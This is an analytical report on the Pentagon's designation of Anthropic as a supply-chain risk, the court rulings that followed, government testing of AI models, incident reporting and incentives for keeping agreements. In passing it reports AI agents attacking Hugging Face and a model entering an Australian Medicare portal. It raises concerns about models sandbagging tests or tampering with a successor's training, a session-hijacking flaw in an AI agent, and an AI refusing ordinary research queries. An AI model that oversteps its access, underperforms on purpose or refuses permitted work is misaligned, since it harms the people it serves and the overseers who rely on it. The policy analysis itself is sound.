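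On 3 March Hegseth determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under both § 3252 and FASCSA. The reasoning in the California record came from a four-page memorandum Michael had completed the day before. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. He also objected that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press and had questioned the military's use of its technology during active operations.

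The evidence for the last two operational complaints was thin. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic said the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. The complaint about questioning came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use in question. Still, a military has reason to worry that officers might have to call a supplier during an operation.

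Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because a challenge to a FASCSA exclusion goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while the rest of the dispute could go to the district court in San Francisco. The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the designation was a response to the company's attempt to limit military use, not to its public criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Lin was not persuaded, and on 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures while the case continued. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

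On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to a single company against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI technology during an active conflict, the war with Iran. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic therefore stayed in force even though Lin had blocked the wider measures.

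In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and the Fifth by punishing Anthropic without first giving it a hearing. She also found that the § 3252 designation exceeded the statute and was arbitrary. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining justification was that it did not trust Anthropic, and it cited the company's public criticism as the reason. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps.

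The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. According to Steptoe, the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

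Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the California record. The refusals discussed there took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The remark about an operation did not lead to any attempt to stop that operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical reading by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On that reasoning, almost any developer could present a risk.

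On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former senior national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, both former national security advisers. According to MeriTalk, their main procedural point was that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, so the reasons came after the decision.

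On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump had taken the same side eight days earlier, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse expects the court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but a dissent and a conflicting judgment in California improve Anthropic's chances.

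### Why the two courts could disagree

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as requiring a hostile actor, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic was a critic and a difficult negotiator, but nobody produced evidence that it meant to sabotage anything.

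FASCSA covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it and therefore also implies malice. The majority read the word on its own. It reasoned that a supplier that changed its model for sincere moral reasons would still be manipulating it, and that a soldier relying on the model would be in the same danger. According to Steptoe, the majority held only that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, and did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 does or her finding that Anthropic had none. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought both statutes require malicious intent.

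So far the two judgments are compatible, since a government can lack power under one law and have it under another, but they conflict on the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal link and held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin had considered that explanation and answered that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and that talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the dispute became public.

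The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the breakdown, and thought it was fair enough to let Anthropic contest the decision afterwards.

The two courts also reviewed measures of different breadth. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defence contractor, which no reading of § 3252 could support. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Defense Department's own supply chain. A court could easily find the narrower measure reasonable and the broader ones abusive, even if the same officials had adopted them all for the same reasons.

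### The best case for the Pentagon

Commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work. If a supplier can object to a mission, or train its next model to decline certain tasks, people may die during a dispute over the terms of service. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, who warned at a hearing that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software" so that it failed to do what the department expected.

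The argument applies whatever the supplier's motive, because a supplier that refuses on principle is just as unavailable as one that refuses out of spite. The department also can't easily check a large AI model for itself. Government lawyers told Lin in July that such models are too enormous and opaque to evaluate like hardware, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. If inspection can't settle the matter, the buyer has to rely more on the maker's character and stated intentions.

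Another argument concerns democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can prohibit a use of force, but neither can vote out Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

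These are good reasons to end a contract and perhaps to keep a product out of combat systems, but poor reasons to remove Claude from the Department of Veterans Affairs or to forbid an aircraft manufacturer to use it for accounting. The argument from opacity would also rule out the models that replaced Claude, since it applies equally to them.

Michael has since described the problem more broadly. In a television interview on 20 November, he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which made the company a risk to a department whose suppliers build weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That does not match the negotiating record before Lin, in which only two exclusions remained in dispute. If Anthropic's terms did rule out this work in practice, the Pentagon's practical objection would be much stronger.

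### The best case for Anthropic

A developer usually knows more than its customers about where a model fails, so a limit on use can be a warning about safety. If a developer can lose its other customers by stating such a limit, a prudent one will say less about its model's faults or remove the limit. The former officials make the same point in their brief, warning that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage the people who understand the technology best from debating its misuse.

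The precedent could reach well beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether supply-chain risks now include a logistics company that will not send unprotected staff into a war zone, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying its bills. Both could interrupt a military operation without hostile intent.

Anthropic's position is weaker on surveillance than on weapons. It has special technical knowledge of whether Claude can identify targets reliably, but how much the state may watch its citizens is a political question, better settled by statute than by a private veto. Anthropic answered that no such statute exists yet, because lawmakers wrote the present rules before AI could combine scattered data about millions of people.

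So far there is little sign that the designation has frightened other developers into dropping their limits. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 8 July, four months after the designation, OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. A deterrent effect may appear later, or it may be hard to observe, because a smaller firm could decide not to ask for such limits and no one has published a count of these decisions.

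### What the fight cost

Anthropic told the court in March that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but notes that this is the company's own estimate, not an amount set by a court.

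Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025, and its share offering in November was the largest ever. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* links the company's return to an operating loss to computing costs and a donation charge, not to the Pentagon. These figures cannot show what Anthropic would have earned without the designation. They are also little evidence of what the wider ban would have done, because Lin blocked it after a month.

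The Pentagon has not published what it spent on replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, six months after the designation. Work on Maven, the military data system run by Palantir, had moved months earlier. In the meantime, the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. The department had just called Claude an unacceptable threat, but it kept using the model because it could not replace it quickly enough.

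OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI supplied the replacements. OpenAI had announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and by the end of August both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were available on GenAI.mil. Michael, the official in charge of the switch, said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but these are his impressions, not test results.

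An unnamed official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official blamed features missing from the government systems, such as the ability to build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. The comparison therefore shows how far military users' tools lagged behind the best commercial ones, whichever company's model they had, rather than the effect of losing Claude.

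Michael also saw a benefit in the dispute. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, because any one supplier may fall behind. Having several suppliers also makes a refusal by one of them less damaging. The department could have sought more suppliers without designating anyone, though the dispute gave it a deadline.

The dispute also harmed other contractors. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and been forced to rebuild products that contained work done with Claude. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, companies whose contracts include the FASCSA clauses may have to find and report any use of Anthropic's products in work under those contracts, and stop it if the department orders them to. The rules remain unclear. By mid-October the department had not posted the formal exclusion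 order that it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe, and it had suggested restricting some systems in ways that may exceed its legal authority.

### Cooperation on Mythos

While the two sides were in court, other parts of the government worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model and gave government partners access to it. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and both sides' conduct suggests the talks were friendly. According to news reports cited in Lin's judgment, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. In May Michael himself called the model "a separate national security moment".

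The cooperation has since grown. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (1 December 2026), public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for American government work. Some participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic did not disclose how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed, so the number is weak evidence of how much safer the systems became. The contractor Booz Allen said that one analyst using an earlier version reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

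Lin thought this cooperation undermined the government's case, since officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to let the same company examine critical software. The D.C. Circuit thought the government's continued work with Anthropic was limited. The apparent contradiction is partly resolved if officials feared refusal in combat, because a tool that searches code for flaws does not take part in a strike. A fear of sabotage is harder to reconcile with the cooperation, since someone who can see the weaknesses of a government network is better placed to harm it than someone who supplies a chatbot.

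### Which explanations fit

A commitment problem explains the dispute better than ignorance of what the other side wanted. After three months of exchanging drafts, each side knew the two clauses on which the other would not yield, but no clause could assure the Pentagon that Anthropic's next model would behave as promised. However, if Lin is right that the purpose was to make a public example of a critic, officials wanted the punishment itself, and a better contract would not have prevented it.

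The timing suggests that publicity made the dispute worse. The private emails remained respectful, and the threats came after both sides had argued in the press. By the end of February, neither Hegseth nor Amodei could have conceded without embarrassing himself in front of his supporters. This fits Fearon's point that public signals are more believable and harder to retreat from. Secrecy would not necessarily be better, since the public has an interest in knowing whether the military may use AI for surveillance.

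OpenAI's readiness to sign reduced what the Pentagon stood to lose by breaking with Anthropic, which seems to have made the break easier to start. It doesn't seem to have made the break easier to finish, since moving the classified work took more than half a year. The Mythos talks also suggest that cooperation depends more on the task than on general goodwill, because both sides want secure software and neither had to give up a principle to get it.

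One dispute cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because all of them were present at once, along with a war, an administration openly hostile to Anthropic's politics, and a new rule that officials had to apply to every supplier. Much of the evidence also comes from people who were trying to win a lawsuit. The nearest comparison is OpenAI, which says it obtained similar limits and has kept its contracts. But OpenAI negotiated in a few days, while the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were collapsing, and it had not spent the winter criticising the department. Its ban on using AI "to direct" autonomous weapons may also leave the Pentagon more room than Anthropic's wording did. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI got a contract while Anthropic got a designation.

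## What governments can see inside AI firms

Government lawyers told Judge Lin that officials cannot check a large AI model as they would check hardware. If that is right, officials depend heavily on what the model's developer chooses to show them. The developer is usually the first to learn what a new model can do, how its own staff use it and whether something has gone wrong. It may gain by keeping quiet, because evidence of a dangerous ability can lead to restrictions and news of an incident can drive customers away.

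Governments have secret information that AI developers may lack. Intelligence agencies know which networks foreign services are trying to enter, and weapons laboratories know which steps in making a weapon are hard. Without this knowledge, a developer's engineers may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is textbook chemistry or the step an attacker was missing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government testing, argues that private evaluators cannot replace it because they lack capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

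Firms and governments can both benefit when a firm lets cleared officials test a model before release. The officials tell the firm which answers to block without revealing the intelligence behind their advice, and the state gets early warning of what criminals and rival powers may soon be able to do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies the same kind of exchange to software flaws. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Together they are to find and confirm flaws and decide which to repair first.

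### How a government test works

Government testing of an AI model starts with the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as every major American frontier lab, though Meta is not among them.

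The developer also supplies the version to be tested, often one with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model on sale might refuse to explain how to break into a power company's network, and its refusals would tell a tester little about whether it could. The ability matters because users find ways around refusals, and a thief who copies the model's files can train it to stop refusing. Testers also need the finished product to check whether its safeguards work. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, the results may no longer apply to the product it sells.

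CAISI mainly examines whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The conduct of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, is harder to examine. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such evaluations, says in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that no standard process exists yet for testing how safely agents act. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so a serious mistake along the way goes unnoticed unless somebody reads every step.

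Experts from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The public sees less of the results than it used to. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. By August 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and Congress was asking why.

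If a result is bad, CAISI can tell the developer and ask for changes. NIST calls these "voluntary product improvements", so the developer can decline. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, but NIST did not say how thorough the evaluations were or how many led to a change.

At least one finding led to a change. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, but the account is its own, and it had an interest in describing a quick repair. There is no comparable public account of a test result that delayed a release. The government has held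 back models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence in the Anthropic case.

UK AISI also relies on agreements. Microsoft announced one alongside its agreement with CAISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, the company gave the British testers versions of its models without the usual refusals, along with non-public details of its safeguards against biological misuse, and they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Testers with inside information can find weaknesses faster than outsiders would, but the firm has to trust them with information that could be used to defeat its safeguards.

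### What happened to the mandatory review

In early May 2026, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a compulsory review of AI models before release. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was already voluntary, but it gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

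Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. He said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, as CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reported. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned to warn him that the order would slow innovation, according to press reports cited in Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

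Under the order, officials could get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that will use it to find flaws in important software. The order sets no minimum. Many news reports, including WKNO's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), described the 30 days as coming before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners long before it planned a wider release, so officials could get access to a model like that well ahead of the public.

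The order also covers less than CAISI's agreements do. The NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a biological virus would not be covered by the order.

A White House official said in early August that the voluntary AI testing framework was finished on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the date companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker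 could learn from them, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. The order's wording contradicts this description, but the delay of GPT 5.6 supports it. A firm can decline a voluntary test, but the government can still restrict its exports. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly calls the order voluntary in form but points to the lasting institutions it creates. The government's informal power may make testing less informative, because a developer that fears officials will use a result against it under unpublished rules has reason to show them as little as possible. If the rules were published, developers would at least know which results could stop a release.

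Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That would protect firms from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through.

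| Arrangement | What the government gets | Binding? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | No | Five developers taking part |
| UK AISI agreements | Models and details of safeguards, as each firm agrees | No | In use |
| Executive order of 2 June | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days | No | Framework finished but not known to be public |
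| White House accord | Unsettled; firms promise internal and external audits | No | Signed in September |
| EU AI Act | Safety-testing and incident-reporting duties for the most powerful models | Yes | In force since 2024 |
| American AI Security Act | Models and training information 30 to 60 days before release | Would be | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports within 15 days | Would be | In committee |
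| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside the firms | Would be | Discussion draft |

### How long two incidents stayed hidden

Testing before release cannot catch everything, so governments also need to hear about failures. Whether a firm reports one depends partly on who else might find out. If exposure after a cover-up would cost the firm four times as much as disclosure, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. Exposure is likely if the victim has noticed the attack, but unlikely if only the firm's logs show what happened.

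OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had come forward. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

The other case took much longer. An OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI became aware of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It took between 10 and 40 days to inform the government, depending on when in August it found out.

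In both cases the developer was slow to learn what its model had done. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten only the time after discovery, which in the Australian case was probably the smaller part of the delay. A firm has to monitor its models closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens to shorten the time before discovery. A badly designed deadline could discourage this monitoring if a firm that looks harder finds more incidents it must report.

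Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The Australian incident happened during training, so the bill might not cover it either. Even if it did, the developer would have to report to the department, not to the government whose website the model had entered.

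European law already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovery. California's definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in at a statistics portal.

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article appeared on the day OpenAI informed Australia. A firm can sincerely want such a law and still report late without one, because being more candid than its rivals puts it at a disadvantage that a law covering every firm would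 remove.

Congress can also demand information without passing a new law, because its committees can subpoena documents and executives. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have signalled that their oversight will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Subpoenas may reveal what a firm knew and when, but usually months after officials could have acted on it.

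### Models used only inside the firm

A review that starts shortly before release misses models that the developer is already using internally. These may be its most capable models, and they may work on its code and have access to its computers. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Australian break-in required a public release. If a model tampered with its successor's training, the damage could also occur before any outside tester saw either model.

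Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now write their developers' internal code. Advocates of regulation worry that the systems do more of this work on their own while revealing less about their reasoning. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, says it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". Firms have sometimes let CAISI test unreleased models, but they choose when to do so. Under the June order, they could use a model internally for a year without reaching the 30-day period.

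In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month. Unlike a tester who has access to a finished model for a few weeks, an embedded evaluator could in principle watch a training run, read incident logs and see which permissions staff give a model.

The usefulness of embedding evaluators will depend on the terms. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what independent evaluation firms see and can dispense with their evaluations. An evaluator who reports only to the company also adds little to what a government knows. To keep governments informed, evaluators would need to be free to tell officials about a serious danger and protected from dismissal for doing so. The administration has given frontier developers until 31 December to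 hire external safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. It would let CAISI require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. A reworked version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would demand less. It would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

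Testing every internal model raises practical objections. Developers produce many versions during training, and waiting weeks for approval of each would nearly halt the work. CAISI's budget is also too small for it to keep up. A narrower rule could require testing only when a version passes a set level of ability, or before staff let it change code or act on the internet without supervision. Regulators would still need someone inside the firm to tell them when a version had reached that point.

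### The risks of sharing

A foreign intelligence service would want to steal a model without safeguards, and every additional organisation with access gives it another place to steal it from. The June order therefore makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protection. Firms can reduce the risk of theft by letting officials test a model on company servers instead of handing over its files. Evaluators embedded in a firm may also learn how it trains its models and later work for a competitor. Strict nondisclosure terms protect the firm against this, but they can also stop an evaluator from warning the public.

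Firms also have to consider how the government might use what it learns. The June order gives officials a role in choosing the trusted partners that get early access to a model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that such powers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic has particular reason to worry because Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum behind its supply-chain-risk designation, now belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, the group Trump created in October to lead his AI policy. A firm will share more with a testing body that keeps its results from officials who buy from the firm or are fighting it in court.

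The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in October it planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters say working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear political staff will soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. The centre's reports are no longer public, so outsiders would have trouble telling who is right.

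The testers also depend on the companies they test. A developer that dislikes a report can take longer to share its next model or offer a weaker version, and no law requires it to do better. British officials have another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the new biosecurity initiative will use credits and access provided by the two companies. Testing bodies can reduce this dependence by publishing which firms gave them access, which version they tested and how long they had it, even when the results have to stay secret.

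Governments also depend on AI firms for expertise, because many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days, and The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head. Common remedies for a conflict of interest include selling shares and barring staff from testing their former employer. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would leave the government with testers who are independent but less able to tell when a firm is hiding something.

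## Promises, penalties and the incentive to keep agreements

Most of what American officials can see inside an AI firm depends on the firm keeping its promises. A firm would face no legal penalty for withdrawing from its CAISI agreement or dismissing its outside evaluators. Such promises can still hold if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other and would lose more later by breaking them than they would gain now.

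### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a firm promises to test its models thoroughly before release, and the government promises in return to let the firm choose its release dates. They repeat this exchange every year. A side that breaks its promise while the other keeps it gets T, the temptation. If both keep their promises, each gets R, the reward. If both break them, each gets P, the punishment. A side that keeps its promise while the other breaks it gets S, the worst result. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S.

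If an AI firm and a government dealt with each other only once, each would do better by breaking its promise, whatever the other did. Both would therefore break their promises and get the payoff P, although both prefer R, the payoff they would get if both kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can change the outcome. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a side values next year compared with this one, and suppose that one breach ends the cooperation for good. A side that always keeps its promise gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that breaks it gets T once and P every year after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays if

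δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5, so each side will keep the deal only if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If the payoff for breaking the deal rises to T = 9, the threshold rises to 6/8 = 0.75. A firm with a δ of 0.6 would keep its promise in the first case and break it in the second.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

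The formula also assumes that each side notices a breach within the year. If the government takes k years to notice, the firm collects T for k years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A two-year delay raises the threshold in the first example from 0.5 to about 0.71, so the firm has less incentive to keep its promise even if it is certain to be punished eventually.

An agreement with a known final year is even harder to sustain. Nobody can punish a breach in the last year, so both sides break their promises then. In the year before, both know that cooperation will end anyway, so they lose nothing by breaking their promises. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

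Nobody knows when the last round of AI development will come, or whether there will be one. A firm may believe, however, that the first developer to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. This belief raises T, because the payoff from defecting is larger, and lowers δ, because there may be no later rounds that matter. Suppose the firm values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's and sees a 40 percent chance that the race will be over by then. Its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is enough to sustain cooperation when T is 5 but not when T is 9. Officials who share the belief have a similar reason to break a promise to the firm.

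People do not always reason back from the end like this. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed that even a small chance of facing a partner who returns cooperation can keep both sides cooperating until near the end. Still, the expected future matters in practice. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found that students cooperated more when a game could always continue than when they knew which round was the last, even though the expected length was the same.

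### Flexible and strict enforcement

The political scientist John Scholz applied this dilemma to regulation in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). In his game, the firm either complies with the purpose of the law or evades it. The agency is either flexible, overlooking trivial violations and giving the firm time to fix the others, or strict, applying every rule to the letter. The table uses the payoffs from above with S = 0 and gives the firm's payoff first.

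| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm that evades a flexible agency saves the money it would have spent on safety. An agency that is strict with a compliant firm gets safety and a record of tough enforcement, while the firm pays for measures that protect nobody. If each side fears being exploited, the firm evades, the agency is strict, and they spend money on lawyers that could have gone into safety.

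Scholz proposes that the agency start out flexible, become strict with a firm that evades, and forgive it once it complies again. Forgiveness keeps an honest mistake from ruining the relationship, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating. A firm that evades once gets 5 that year and 0 the next, when it has to comply under a strict agency. If it complies throughout, it gets 3 in each of those years. The firm does at least as well by complying if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.67, compared with 0.5 when one breach ends the cooperation for good.

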